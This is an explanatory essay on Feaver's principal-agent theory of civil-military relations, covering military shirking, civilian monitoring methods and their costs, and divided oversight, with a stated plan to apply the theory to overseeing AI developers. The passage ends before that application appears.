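# The principal-agent theory of civil-military relations: monitoring, shirking and punishment, and its use for overseeing AI developers

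## The problem of civilian control and the principal-agent approach

In the study of civil-military relations, agency theory is an account of how elected civilians get soldiers to carry out civilian decisions. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, developed it between the mid-1990s and 2003, adapting a framework from economics and focusing mostly on the United States. Civilians are the principal, who delegates a task and has the right to direct it, and the military is the agent, who carries out the task and knows more about it than the principal does. The agent either works, which means doing what the principal wants in the way the principal wants it done, or shirks by pursuing its own preferences instead. Its choice depends largely on whether it expects the principal to detect and punish shirking.

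The next sections cover working and shirking, monitoring, and punishment in turn, then combine them in a numerical game and compare its predictions with the American record. Boards and governments also delegate to AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and the later sections examine how much of Feaver's logic applies to that relationship. In that case, the agent is the company, not its models.

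### Strong enough and subordinate enough

A society that raises an army because it fears other armies must then worry about its own. Owens (2003), in *Civilian Rumsfeld*, finds this worry in Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates wants guardians who, like good guard dogs, are dangerous to enemies and gentle to friends. Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, described the problem as how to have a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask but subordinate enough to do only what civilians authorize.

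A government that keeps its army weak for fear of a coup may lose the next war, but building a strong army gives its officers the means to take over. Blankshain (2020), in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*, places defeat and coup at the two ends of a continuum, with a wide range of outcomes between them. Following Feaver, Blankshain lists some of the problems in that range, which can arise without a coup. A military can drain society of resources, pull it into wars the public does not want, or resist civilian direction.

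Feaver (2003), in *Armed Servants*, opens with the question "How do civilians control the military?" and separates two meanings. The first is how civilians impose their will at all on people who have nearly all the guns. The second is how control works from day to day where civilian supremacy can be taken as given, as in a mature democracy. The book and its theory are about the second.

The 2009 Afghanistan review shows that civilian control can be in question even when nobody expects a coup. President Obama had ordered a full review of the war's strategy, and top commanders, including General Stanley McChrystal, pushed for a fully resourced counterinsurgency and a controversial new commitment of troops. According to Brooks, writing in *International Security* in 2020, they seemed to underplay the political and strategic obstacles to their plan and to be closed to other options. Their appeals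 to allies in Congress and the press also left a public impression that they were limiting the president's options. Obama had the legal authority to decide throughout, but it was doubtful how much of the choice was still his by the time he made it.

Soldiers get this kind of influence more from expertise and prestige than from weapons. The historian Richard Kohn therefore sets a demanding test for civilian control, which requires civilians to frame the alternatives and define the discussion as well as make the final decision. *Agency Theory*, a paper on whether Feaver's model suits Africa's newer democracies, includes Kohn's test and quotes the premise behind civilian control: "In a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong." Without that premise, there would be no control problem, only a question of who knew best, and a general who quietly replaced a bad policy with a better one would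 have done nothing objectionable.

### The car owner and the mechanic

*Agency Theory* compares civilians who take military advice to a car owner at a garage. The owner, who is the principal, does not know why the car will not start. The mechanic knows or can find out, but is also paid for the repair and earns more from a new gearbox than a new fuse. The owner can refuse the gearbox, but has to rely on information from someone who gains from the more expensive repair. Similarly, officers who dislike a mission have a reason to overstate its cost or the threat it would meet, while those who would accept it but want to run fewer risks have a reason to ask for overwhelming force.

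The problem arises when the two sides' interests conflict and one side cannot fully observe the other's actions. A popular account of contract theory from the Nobel Prize (2018) organisation illustrates this with insurance. Full insurance would be harmless if everyone were equally careful regardless of who paid for accidents, or if the insurer could see each careless act and refuse to pay for it. The same applies to the garage. A mechanic who cared only about the owner's budget could work in secret without causing a problem. An owner who could follow every step of the work could simply reward work and punish shirking, like the employer with perfect monitoring in Social Science Space's summary of Bengt Holmström's research on incentives.

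Moral hazard is the economists' term for the danger that an agent, once hired, will act in its own interest in ways the principal cannot see. For example, a mechanic can bill for four hours on a shorter repair because the car's owner is in the waiting room and cannot see the work.

Adverse selection is the danger before hiring. Here the agent's type is hidden, its honesty or competence, and the principal has to choose without knowing it. The term covers more than the chance of a bad pick, because hidden quality can drive the good candidates away. George Akerlof showed this in 1970 with used cars, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) sets out the argument in algebra. Some invented prices make it easier to follow. Half the cars on sale are good and half are bad. Buyers would pay $10,000 for a good one and $4,000 for a bad one; sellers would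 part with a good one for $8,000 and a bad one for $3,000. If everyone could tell the cars apart, all of them would change hands to mutual benefit. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so the most they will offer is the average value:

½ × $10,000 + ½ × $4,000 = $7,000

No owner of a good car accepts $7,000, so the good cars leave the market. Buyers realize that only bad cars remain, and the price drops to what a bad car is worth.

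This problem has partial remedies. Michael Spence, who shared the 2001 economics prize with Akerlof and Joseph Stiglitz, showed that a good type can prove itself by doing something visible that would not be worthwhile for a bad type. For example, a garage that repairs cars properly can offer a long guarantee that would bankrupt a garage that does poor work. Stiglitz showed that the less informed side can also act first, by offering a menu of contracts from which different types will choose differently. An insurer, for instance, can attract careful customers by pairing low premiums with high deductibles.

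Both dangers also arise in the military, but in different forms. A dissatisfied car owner can go to another garage, but a government seldom has a second army to hire. Adverse selection therefore arises mainly in choosing senior officers, all of whom have good reason to look diligent and obedient at promotion time. *Agency Theory* also endorses Feaver's suggestion that the personality suited to battle may well be difficult to supervise. Moral hazard differs in that soldiers, unlike the mechanic, have views about what their work is used for, because some of them may die doing it. Their readiness to die also gives them a moral standing that the mechanic lacks and that civilians can find awkward to overrule.

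Economists disagree about how best to address moral hazard. Some favour better monitoring. Others think monitoring is wasteful and would rather bring the agent's preferences closer to the principal's, so that less monitoring is needed. Feaver drew on both approaches, so he could accommodate the older theory he was trying to replace, which was almost entirely about preferences.

### Huntington's bargain

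The older theory comes from Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Huntington held that the way to keep an army both strong and obedient is to make its officers professionals, like doctors, with specialised expertise, a responsibility to society and a corporate identity. Civilians decide on policy and grand strategy, and officers run operations and tactics without civilian interference. In return, the officers stay out of politics and obey whoever legitimately governs. Huntington called this bargain "objective control" and contrasted it with "subjective control", in which civilians intrude on the military's own sphere and, he thought, ruin its ability to fight. American officers absorbed Huntington's theory thoroughly. Brooks quotes Major General William Rapp, a former commandant of the Army War College, as saying that soldiers have grown up on Huntington's logic since they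 were junior lieutenants.

From his 1996 article onwards, Feaver argued that Huntington's theory relies too heavily on the word "professionalism". It holds that a professional army obeys because obedience is part of being professional. An essay on Huntington's book at Classics of Strategy states the doctrine as "a military that does not obey is not professional." That is true by definition, so it cannot explain why any particular army obeys or help anyone predict when one will stop. The sociologist Morris Janowitz, Huntington's main rival, wanted officers to share the values of civilian society instead of living apart from it. Feaver thought this made little difference to day-to-day control, since Janowitz too relied on officers submitting voluntarily.

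*Agency Theory* suggests a way to defend Huntington against the charge of circularity. If officers obey in exchange for autonomy, then autonomy is a reward, and their obedience has a cause outside the definition. This defence seems right, but it makes Huntington an early agency theorist with an incomplete theory. A reward works as an incentive only if someone can notice when officers fail to obey and withdraw it, and Huntington's account includes no mechanism for either. His prediction about the Cold War also failed, but the logical gap would exist even if it had come true.

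### From the 1996 article to *Armed Servants*

Feaver had personal reasons to be careful with Huntington, one of his dissertation mentors. In the preface to *Armed Servants*, Feaver dates the project to his dissatisfaction with existing theory while writing *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a book on civilian control of American nuclear weapons. He then spent 1993 and 1994 on the staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, where he could closely watch civilians and officers deal with each other. The 1996 article was mostly criticism and ended with a short list of criteria for a new theory.

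Feaver introduced the new theory in a 1998 article, "Crisis as Shirking". By then people were talking of a crisis in American civil-military relations, and Feaver proposed to explain the friction with a simple game. In the game, civilians decide how intrusively to monitor the military, and the military decides whether to work or shirk. One possible outcome is the kind of friction seen under President Clinton, where civilians monitor intrusively and the military shirks anyway. *Armed Servants* followed in 2003, with material from both articles, an informal and a formal version of the theory, and long chapters on the Cold War and the 1990s. In a review of the book, Welch (2005) thought that Feaver had challenged an established framework and forced people to reconsider it, which few scholars manage to do.

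In Owens's summary, the more burdensome monitoring is for civilians, the less intrusively they will monitor, which makes them less likely to detect shirking. The military weighs the chances of being caught and then punished against what it would gain by having its own way.

Feaver's one real departure from the standard models concerns the chance of punishment. In his words, quoted in *Agency Theory*, "traditional principal-agent treatments assume punishment is automatic". In those models, an employer who catches an employee stealing always fires the employee. Feaver dropped this assumption because a president may not dare to dismiss a general who is more popular than the president.

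How well monitoring deters shirking depends on how often civilians punish what they detect. Suppose they detect 80 percent of shirking. If punishment always follows, an officer who shirks has an 80 percent chance of being punished. If civilians punish only a quarter of what they detect, the chance falls to 0.8 × 0.25, or 20 percent, and even perfect detection would raise it only to 25 percent. A government in that position could spend heavily on inspectors and gain very little obedience, and a model that assumes automatic punishment could not explain why.

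### Where the theory applies

Feaver limited the theory to countries where the military already sees itself as the servant of civilians and accepts their right to punish it. He thought the United States and other advanced democracies met this condition but that many other countries might not. The condition is a large one, because it requires some of the willingness to submit that Feaver had criticised Huntington for assuming. Feaver requires less of it, since officers have to accept that civilians may punish them but do not have to want to obey.

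*Agency Theory* disputes the limit. The paper argues that wherever a real civilian government and an army both exist, each will manoeuvre for advantage, so the model applies. Governments too weak to punish their own soldiers might get help from outside. In 1998 the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc, intervened in Lesotho in response to a suspected coup, and the African Union excluded Mauritania after the coup there in 2005, though the paper concedes that the exclusion did not reverse the coup. Both cases also concern coups, the question Feaver had set aside. For everyday shirking over budgets or strategy, the paper suggests milder sanctions, such as expelling a country's officers from foreign military colleges, but it gives no example of their use for that purpose. The argument shows that outside punishment is possible, but not yet that it changes armies' daily conduct.

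Feaver has since come to agree in part with the people he criticised. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) wrote that in the 1996 article he had been "right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice". Thirty years of American experience had persuaded him that norms are important and that the civilians' right to be wrong puts great strain on military professionalism. He now wants scholars to help strengthen the norms that build trust between civilians and the military.

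## What counts as working and what counts as shirking

An army can carry out every order and still shirk in Feaver's sense, because civilians want political control as well as protection. Feaver divides each of these aims into three more specific goals, which *Agency Theory* lists.

The functional goals concern the task itself. Civilians want the military to do what they asked, in the way they asked if they specified one, with full effort and reasonable competence. Competence differs from the other goals because an army can do a job badly even when it wants exactly what its civilian leaders want, and threatening to punish it won't give it skills it lacks.

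The relational goals concern who is in charge. Civilians want to make the key policy decisions in substance and not only on paper, and to choose which decisions to leave to the military. They also want officers to avoid anything that would weaken civilian supremacy in the long run, even while carrying out orders.

Letting civilians choose which decisions to delegate breaks with Huntington, who reserved operations and tactics for officers. *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (Feaver, 2015) argues that new weapons and doctrines keep upsetting any fixed boundary, so civilians draw the line themselves and may later move it. In the 1999 Kosovo campaign, for example, civilians picked bombing targets. A general who selects targets after civilians have delegated the choice is working, but one who keeps selecting them after civilians take the choice back is shirking, however good the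 targets are.

An officer can meet the functional goals and fail the relational ones. In an invented case, a president asks for ways to protect a threatened city abroad. The general in charge favours a large ground force and offers three plans: that force, an air campaign that the staff has designed to look hopeless, and doing nothing. The president picks the ground force, and the army carries out the plan quickly and well. The civilians get what they ordered, but the general has in effect made the decision for them. Sulmasy and Yoo (2007), in *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military*, add that this would be a problem even if the civilians would have reached the same decision on their own.

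### What officers want

Feaver assumes that officers have three preferences. One is for particular policies, above all those that avoid needless risk to soldiers' lives and give them overwhelming superiority in battle. Sulmasy and Yoo write that, in practice, officers tend to want larger forces, fewer political limits on tactics, more information about the enemy and higher defence budgets. Civilians may care more about cost, or want a small operation to support a diplomatic aim.

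Officers also want as little civilian interference as possible. This can cause conflict even when the two sides agree on policy, because they may still disagree about who should decide.

The remaining preference is for honour, which includes the belief that a good officer obeys civilians. The older theories relied on this belief, but Feaver treats it as one preference among several. Honour narrows the preference gap, which is how much more the agent gains from following its own wishes than the principal's. An officer who could safely delay an unwelcome order may carry it out promptly because delay would be dishonourable. But honour may not be enough if the officer thinks the order will waste lives.

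Honour helps civilians only if officers think it requires obedience. *Twice the Citizen*, which draws on surveys of officers, veterans and West Point cadets, argues that officers who feel superior to civilian society are likely to favour appealing to the public, insisting that civilians follow their advice, and reserving whole policy areas for the military. All three conflict with Feaver's relational goals, but an officer could do any of them with a clear conscience. Each service's culture also shapes what its officers consider honourable. *#Reviewing Four Guardians*, a Strategy Bridge review of a book on those cultures, points out that officers can be faithful to their service's principles and still contribute to poor policy if the principles do not suit the problem.

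### Shirking short of disobedience

American officers seldom refuse an order outright, but they have easier ways to resist. They can inflate estimates of the troops, time or casualties a mission would involve until civilians give up on it. Sulmasy and Yoo say this apparently happened in planning for Somalia and Haiti in the 1990s. Officers can also accept an order and then carry it out slowly, which may be enough to defeat a policy if its civilian sponsors will soon leave office. Or they can leak information that makes the policy harder to defend.

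The president and Congress share authority over the military, so officers who dislike a decision by one can also seek support from the other. Sulmasy and Yoo call this dividing the principal. They cite the political scientist Deborah Avant's argument that civilians control the military more firmly in Britain, where the parliamentary system merges the executive and the legislature.

The 1993 dispute over gay service members combined several of these methods. President Clinton wanted to end the ban on openly gay personnel. In Sulmasy and Yoo's account, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, told him directly that they opposed this. The military then lobbied Congress to write the ban into law and coordinated with retired officers who could criticise the president in public, while warnings of mass resignations were leaked to the press. Within months Clinton settled for "Don't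 Ask, Don't Tell", which fell significantly short of his original plan. The Chiefs' meeting with Clinton was ordinary advice, but the campaign that followed is much closer to what Feaver means by shirking.

Officers can also organize the armed forces to remove an option before any president asks for it. Feaver's example is the Army's heavier reliance on reserves after Vietnam. A president could then hardly fight a large war without calling up reservists from all over the country, and would supposedly have to win public support first. People call this the Abrams Doctrine, after General Creighton Abrams, the Army's chief of staff from 1972 to 1974.

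It is doubtful that Abrams intended this. Crane and Gentile (2015) found no document from the time to support the claim in *Understanding the Abrams Doctrine*. The Army had begun moving support units into the reserves in 1969, under Abrams's predecessor, and in 1970 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird ordered all the services to treat reserves as their first source of reinforcements. Abrams then wanted 16 combat divisions from 785,000 soldiers, when earlier plans had produced only a little over 13 from more than 800,000. The staff could create the extra divisions only by moving still more support work to the reserves.

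But General John Vessey, who had worked closely with Abrams, said years later that Abrams had intended to constrain presidents "with malice aforethought". Crane and Gentile give more weight to the documents. Their explanation is simpler, but the lack of a written record is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because an officer with this plan would have had good reason not to write it down.

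The arrangement does not seem to have stopped any president from deploying troops either. Crane and Gentile think it limited no later deployment, and FPRI's *Total Force Policy and the Abrams Doctrine* (2005) finds little evidence that reliance on reserves constrained presidential decisions. If Vessey was right, the Army shirked and gained little by it, but if Crane and Gentile are right, it was mostly carrying out Laird's policy, which counts as working. The reorganisation looks the same in both cases, so an observer would have to know why Abrams did it to tell whether the Army was working or shirking.

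### When advice becomes pressure

Officers have a duty to advise, and good advice often changes civilians' minds, so changing their minds this way is not shirking. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, President Kennedy prepared notes for a discussion with the Joint Chiefs about the advice he wanted from them. The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017) quotes him as saying that the easy answer was military advice, "but I know it is not that simple." Most national problems also had political, economic and psychological sides, which the president had to weigh. He still wanted the Chiefs to present the military side "without fear or hesitation".

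Feaver and Richard Kohn try to say where such advice should stop, in a 2021 article that the National Defense University includes in its readings for senior leaders. They distinguish speaking up, which is telling civilian superiors unwelcome things in private before they decide, from speaking out, which is taking the disagreement to the press or to influential outsiders. Colin Powell's public case against intervention in Bosnia would be an example of speaking out. After the decision, officers must carry out any legal order, even one they think unwise. They also oppose top commanders resigning in protest, because even the threat could force a president to give in.

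Even private advice can put pressure on civilian leaders. Senior officers like to say that they offer their "best military advice". Feaver and Kohn write that this can sound like a threat to civilians, because "best" implies that only one choice is acceptable. If a president rejects the advice and it leaks, critics can use it against the president. Feaver and Kohn think that civilians are entitled to see workable versions of the options they prefer, if only to learn how difficult those options would be. So advice counts as working when officers give it candidly, through proper channels, and include the options they dislike.

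Testimony to Congress is harder to classify. Before confirming top officers, Senate committees make them promise under oath to give their personal professional opinion when asked. Feaver and Kohn regard this as a constitutional duty, but they warn that the White House may see such testimony as insubordination, and that it can be insubordination if officers use it to campaign against a decision. Maurer, a law professor and retired Army lawyer, notes in a 2017 book chapter that Feaver classed Powell's and General Norman Schwarzkopf's 1993 Senate testimony as shirking. They had implicitly argued against the president's proposal by recommending what amounted to the "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" compromise.

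That classification seems too strict if it rests on the testimony alone. Congress is also a principal, and an officer who answers it honestly is doing what one principal asked, even if the other objects. The lobbying around the testimony is better evidence of shirking, because an officer has no duty to lobby.

### The right to be wrong

Feaver's classifications all depend on the civilians' right to be wrong. *Agency Theory* quotes the resulting conclusion that the country is better served "even by foolish working than by enlightened shirking." Civilians have this right, however poor their judgment, because voters can choose and remove them, so it is the voters' job to punish an unwise decision.

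Maurer (2026), in *Defining the Civil-Military Relations Norm in American National Security Law and Practice*, argues that this right is a principle of legal authority and not a norm, since a norm guides people where no law or order tells them what to do. Officers who comply with a decision they think wrong do so because military criminal law and their oath to the Constitution require it. This gives the duty to obey a firmer basis than professional custom, but it does not cover everything that Feaver calls shirking. Much shirking happens before any order is given, and a court-martial would struggle to prove that an officer deliberately inflated a troop estimate.

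Critics can object that the word "shirking" makes sound resistance look like misconduct. In July 2003, for instance, Owens counted officers' criticisms of the Iraq "postwar plan (or lack thereof)" as military shirking. His wording allows that there may have been no plan. The officers may have been doing the country a service, but the label would still apply to them.

A dispute over military courts for terrorism suspects strengthens the objection. President Bush ordered these courts created in 2001, and some military lawyers opposed them, preferring the existing court-martial system. In 2006 the Supreme Court held that the new courts violated the Geneva Conventions. Sulmasy and Yoo nevertheless treat the military lawyers' resistance to the administration's legal policy in this period as a problem of civilian control. Yoo had worked on that policy at the Justice Department, so he was not a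 neutral observer. Civilians' right to be wrong does not extend to illegal orders, which officers must refuse, but here the two sides disagreed about what the law was.

Feaver's best reply is that being right does not give officers the authority to decide. Even if they are right about a war, they should not run a press campaign against the president's policy, and officers who are mistaken will feel just as certain. This is a good argument about who should decide, but it does not show that shirking always leaves a country worse off, and the theory does not need it to. The word "shirking" would cause less trouble if people used it only to describe whose preference the officer followed, but it sounds like an accusation and people use it that way.

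The 2006 decision to send more troops to Iraq, known as the surge, shows that insisting on this right can do harm. *The Right to Be Right* (Feaver 2011) describes a debate between professional supremacists, who worry most that civilians will ignore or micromanage the military in wartime, and civilian supremacists, who would defer to it less. President Bush's key commanders advised against a surge, so deferring to them would have ruled it out. But Feaver thinks that overriding them by the civilian supremacists' rules might have provoked a revolt of the generals and destroyed political support for the policy. Bush mixed the two approaches, and Feaver, who had served on his National Security Council staff, judged that this worked better than either would have alone.

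### Who can tell the difference

A general who pads an estimate to avoid a mission can give the same number as one who honestly expects the mission to be hard. Suppose 100 generals each estimate the troops needed for a different mission, and half the missions are hard. Eighty of the generals are honest, so about 40 of them give a high figure. The other 20 oppose their missions and give a high figure whatever they believe. Civilians receive about 60 high estimates, 20 of them from shirkers, and about 10 of those 20 happen to be correct. A defense secretary who punished every high estimate would punish about two honest generals for each shirker, and would give honest generals a reason to submit low figures for hard missions in the future.

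The outcome may not show whether the military's estimate of the force needed was accurate. If a high estimate persuades civilians to cancel the mission, nobody finds out how much force it would have required. If they send the large force and it wins, a smaller one might have won too.

Delay is just as ambiguous. Feaver and Kohn describe civilians who want to decide as late as possible, to keep the president's options open, and officers who want an early decision so that they have time to plan. Both sides may be acting in good faith, but civilians see foot-dragging when officers are slow to produce alternatives, and officers see a risk to lives when civilians are slow to set clear objectives.

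Civilians' own interests can also affect what they call obstruction. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. Maurer quotes Hegseth as wanting lawyers who "don't exist to attempt to be roadblocks to anything." A military lawyer who warns that a plan is illegal is doing the job, but a civilian who wants the plan to go ahead sees the warning as a roadblock. Feaver holds that civilians also have obligations, including to hear unwelcome advice and not to misrepresent it in public. He left open what officers should do when civilians fail to meet these obligations, but expected the answers to be pragmatic.

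Civilians can judge advice more easily when officers disagree. Distinguished officers advised Bush both for and against the surge, so he could compare their reasons.

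## How civilians monitor the military and what monitoring costs

Presidents cannot count on officers to disagree in front of them, so they need other ways to learn what the military is doing. *Agency Theory* lists six that Feaver identified, ordered roughly from least to most intrusive: incentives, the selection of officers, fire alarms, police patrols, limits on what civilians delegate, and the withdrawal of delegated authority. Limits on delegation are hard to place in this order because a broad rule about when soldiers may fire can be less intrusive than an audit, while a list of approved bombing targets is much more intrusive.

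### Rewards and selection

Companies can give employees a reason to work by sharing profits with them. An army has no profits, so Feaver suggested that civilians could reward obedient officers with more autonomy, as in Huntington's bargain, by monitoring them less intrusively.

Autonomy can also make an army fight better. The American Interest's *Mission Orders and Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2013) describes American officers trained to use their own judgment within their commander's intent. In the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 "Thunder Run" into Baghdad, commanders on the ground took initiatives their superiors had not anticipated. Many of those superiors were also officers, but civilians who grant similar freedom might see similar gains.

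As a monitoring instrument, though, autonomy tells civilians nothing, so they still need another way to learn whether officers have earned it.

Civilians can learn about officers when selecting them. The president appoints the Joint Chiefs and the Senate confirms them, so civilians can study candidates' records and ask about their views. But a new post can change what an officer wants. Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, repeats an example from the economist Gordon Tullock. As head of Germany's submarines, Karl Dönitz vigorously opposed diverting resources to the surface fleet, but after his promotion to command the whole navy he protected the battleships. Similarly, a general whom a president promotes for supporting a reform may stop supporting it in the new post.

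Tullock divided subordinates into courtiers, who owe all their power to the ruler, and barons, who have enough wealth, charisma or expertise to act independently. Wood argues that the Chiefs are closer to barons, even though the president appoints them, because a president cannot easily replace their decades of experience and connections.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

The best-known distinction in this field comes from research on Congress. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) contrasted two ways of watching federal agencies. In a police patrol, the principal inspects the agency whether or not anyone has complained. With a fire alarm, the principal waits for a third party, such as the press or a whistleblower, to report misconduct. They argued that Congress often preferred to rely on fire alarms, which many scholars had mistaken for neglect of oversight.

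Auerswald, Saideman and Tierney (2006), in *How to Kill a Military Career*, apply the distinction between patrols and alarms to military operations. Patrols are good at finding and deterring violations, but they take far more of the principal's resources than alarms do. Alarms work only after a violation has happened and somebody has reported it, and the principal may want to keep the matter secret. The researchers therefore expected civilians to favour patrols during military interventions, when they want to prevent a disaster rather than hear about it afterwards.

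A rival service can raise the alarm about the military, as can journalists, think tanks and even draftees. In 1949, after the administration cancelled the aircraft carrier USS United States, several admirals publicly attacked its decisions. According to Wood, they also leaked information to newspapers about the Air Force's purchase of the B-36 bomber, and Congress opened an inquiry into the ethics of the purchase. The admirals had the expertise to notice problems that a reporter might miss, but they also wanted the carrier reinstated. Civilians who rely on rival services for information will hear about Air Force misconduct when the Navy gains by reporting it, but may not hear about a bad practice that benefits both services. The leaks were also shirking in Feaver's sense, because the admirals were campaigning against a decision that civilians had already made.

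Police patrols include audits, investigative hearings, mandatory reports and Congress's annual review of the defense budget. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) finds that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Selin also treats oversight as a symbol and a signal to others in government, so the number of hearings may be a poor measure of how much legislators learn.

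Patrols can also produce more material than anyone reads. The American military runs hundreds of wargames a year, and one game can lead to a report hundreds of pages long. Senior officials often leave these reports unread, which Wood finds unsurprising. The Chiefs have also refused to show defense secretaries some of the most useful records, the logs of their internal deliberations on strategy and procurement. Inspections work better on physical tasks than on mental ones. An inspector can quickly see whether a mechanic has replaced a tire, but not how much thought a staff has put into a war plan.

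### Delegating less

Civilians can also keep more decisions for themselves. They can write the strategy, approve operational plans, choose equipment and set the rules of engagement, or even pick individual targets, as they did during the Kosovo war. Detailed instructions make some kinds of shirking easier to spot. For example, a general who is given a list of targets has to explain any strike outside it, whereas an order to "weaken the enemy" could justify almost any target.

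Officers still draft most plans and can depart from even a clear instruction. Early in the Cold War, the Air Force received orders to plan bombing that would slow a Soviet advance across Europe. Instead, it planned strategic bombing inside the Soviet Union, the mission it preferred. The order did not prevent the shirking, but made it obvious to anyone who read the plan.

The most intrusive step is to take back authority the military already has. A 1958 law removed the Joint Chiefs from operational control, so that the president and the defense secretary dealt directly with the commands that ran operations. The Chiefs could no longer alter orders on their way down. But officers from the same services still ran the commands, and Wood describes how planning for the 1991 Gulf War split along service lines. The Army and the Marines argued over their areas of operations, and the other services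 kept undermining the Air Force's control of the air campaign. Civilians who withdraw authority from one group of officers usually have to give it to another group, which they must then monitor.

The examples of useful initiative in The American Interest come from the same war. The two accounts are compatible because loose supervision lets one commander exploit an opening and another protect a service's interests.

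### What monitoring costs

Monitoring cost is whatever the principal gives up to monitor intrusively. For civilians overseeing the military, it has three main parts, which the numerical game in a later section combines into a single figure.

Most obviously, monitoring takes time and expertise. Few civilian leaders have much military experience, so they must either learn enough to question a plan or hire people who can. They also have other work. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Nanomanagement* warns that when senior leaders manage a distant action themselves, nobody may be left to plan for what happens after the fighting. It suggests that they do it anyway because a fight against a terrorist network has few front lines and progress is hard to measure, and this uncertainty tends to push decisions up to senior leaders.

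Monitoring can also slow decisions and hurt battlefield performance. Suppose a pilot finds what looks like an enemy convoy. It will be out of reach in 20 minutes, but approval to attack takes 30, and the convoy escapes. If it was in fact carrying refugees, the delay prevented a disaster, so slower decisions are not always worse. Sulmasy and Yoo still warn that very detailed control could harm the mission, especially when the civilians know little about military matters. It is hard to tell how much performance suffers, because civilians may never hear of missed opportunities, and officers, who want more autonomy, have a reason to exaggerate them.

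Monitoring can also cause political friction. Voters generally think well of the military, so a president who quarrels with the Chiefs uses up political capital. Wood writes that such friction has ended several presidents' attempts to reform the Defense Department, and that the threat of public opposition from the services has repeatedly led to defense budget increases that civilians did not want. A president may therefore leave an obvious problem alone even with plenty of time and good advisers.

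### When monitoring became cheaper

Better communications reduced part of this cost. Sulmasy and Yoo describe officials at the Pentagon and the White House receiving more real-time information about operations than ever before, which lets them issue orders that leave officers little discretion. Feaver's theory predicts more intrusive monitoring in these conditions. *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* (Coletta and Feaver, 2006) examines one way officers might respond.

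Coletta and Feaver expected more tacit bargaining, in which the two sides adjust to each other without stating an offer. They predicted that officers would bargain more over the resources the president committed to a crisis as they saw their own autonomy disappearing. Coletta and Feaver compared case studies of limited uses of force from different technological eras and found support for this idea.

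A hypothetical case shows why the bargaining might move to resources. A president wants to send 5,000 troops to a small conflict. A general who expects to be free to improvise might accept that number, planning to avoid the riskiest tasks. If the president can watch and overrule every move, the general has less chance to reduce the danger later and so more reason to insist on 15,000 troops at the start. The president gains control over how the operation runs but may have to send a larger force.

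The evidence for this is suggestive. Enemies and reasons for using force also differed between technological eras, so technology may not explain all of the change. Tacit bargaining is also hard to observe, since a high troop request may be an honest estimate.

### More than one overseer

Dividing authority between the president and Congress also weakens monitoring, because an officer caught shirking by one may be able to turn to the other for protection.

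Avant's *Political Institutions and Military Change* compares the US Army in Vietnam with the British Army in the Boer War and in the Malayan Emergency, a campaign against communist insurgents that began in 1948. Avant assumes that military leaders respond to civilian goals when they expect to be rewarded for it. British officers have little to gain by appealing from the government to Parliament, because the executive and legislature are merged, while American officers can turn to whichever of the president or Congress already agrees with them. According to Auerswald and colleagues' summary of Avant's account of Vietnam, following the president's direction would have diverted the Army from preparing for maneuver warfare in Europe, and the Army could resist because its budget came from Congress.

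These wars differed greatly in scale and in the enemy, so divided authority is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it does help explain how Britain can have firm control without close supervision. *Armed forces, states and threats* (2009), a doctoral thesis at MIT, finds that British civilians leave the military its own sphere of authority, while French institutions let civilians micromanage doctrine, procurement and operations. The thesis attributes the difference to France's history of conflict between civilians and soldiers, which Britain did not share. This fits Feaver's argument that civilians monitor more closely when they expect a larger gap between their preferences and the military's.

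Having two principals can also cause problems for an officer who wants to obey, because if the principals want different things, one of them may see the officer's best attempt to satisfy both as shirking. During the Kosovo war, General Wesley Clark commanded American forces in Europe under the president and the defense secretary, and NATO's forces under the alliance's council. Auerswald and colleagues hypothesized that an officer in this position will follow whichever principal has more control over the officer's career and power, or runs the more thorough police patrols. Clark won the war but lost his post early and had to retire.

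*Civilian Control of the Military* adds that some apparent conflicts between civilians and officers are really fights among civilians in which officers take a side. Dividing authority among civilians can give them more information. In 1949, the admirals could take their complaints to Congress, so legislators heard objections that the administration did not want to publicize. But divided authority also makes it harder for any one overseer to give a final order, and each may leave the tedious inspections to the others.

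### Who monitors the monitors

Civilian officials do most of the monitoring on a president's behalf, such as reading audits and questioning colonels, and Feaver treated them as extensions of the principal. Alves Pimenta (2023), in *How Do We Watch the Watchers?*, argues instead that the civilian staff of a defense ministry are a second agent alongside the military. The two agents may cooperate, or they may compete, in which case each can expose the other's mistakes.

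Alves Pimenta used archives and interviews to compare defense ministries in Brazil, France and the United States. Brazil created its ministry only in 1999, and the military has dominated it. Civilians there work under strong political influence and have little independence from the officers, so the ministry operates mostly as if it had a single agent. In France and the United States, power is more evenly balanced, and civilians bring other perspectives into policy. Alves Pimenta concludes that this balance makes civil-military relations healthier.

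A comparison of three countries with such different political histories cannot show how much of this is due to the ministry's staffing. Politicians who already have firm control of the army may also find it easier to build a strong civilian staff. Still, the study identifies a gap in Feaver's model. A minister may have hundreds of monitors and learn little from them if their careers depend on the officers they are supposed to check.

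The public has the same problem overseeing elected civilians, who are also agents. Blankshain describes a nested delegation, in which the public delegates authority to the government, which delegates the use of force to the military. Elected civilians may monitor the military in ways that help them politically without informing the voters.

### Making the services compete

Long chains of command make all of this harder. Tullock imagined an organization with ten levels, in which people at each level carry out 90 percent of the orders they receive. By the bottom, the share of the leader's wishes that survives is about

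0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, or 35 percent.

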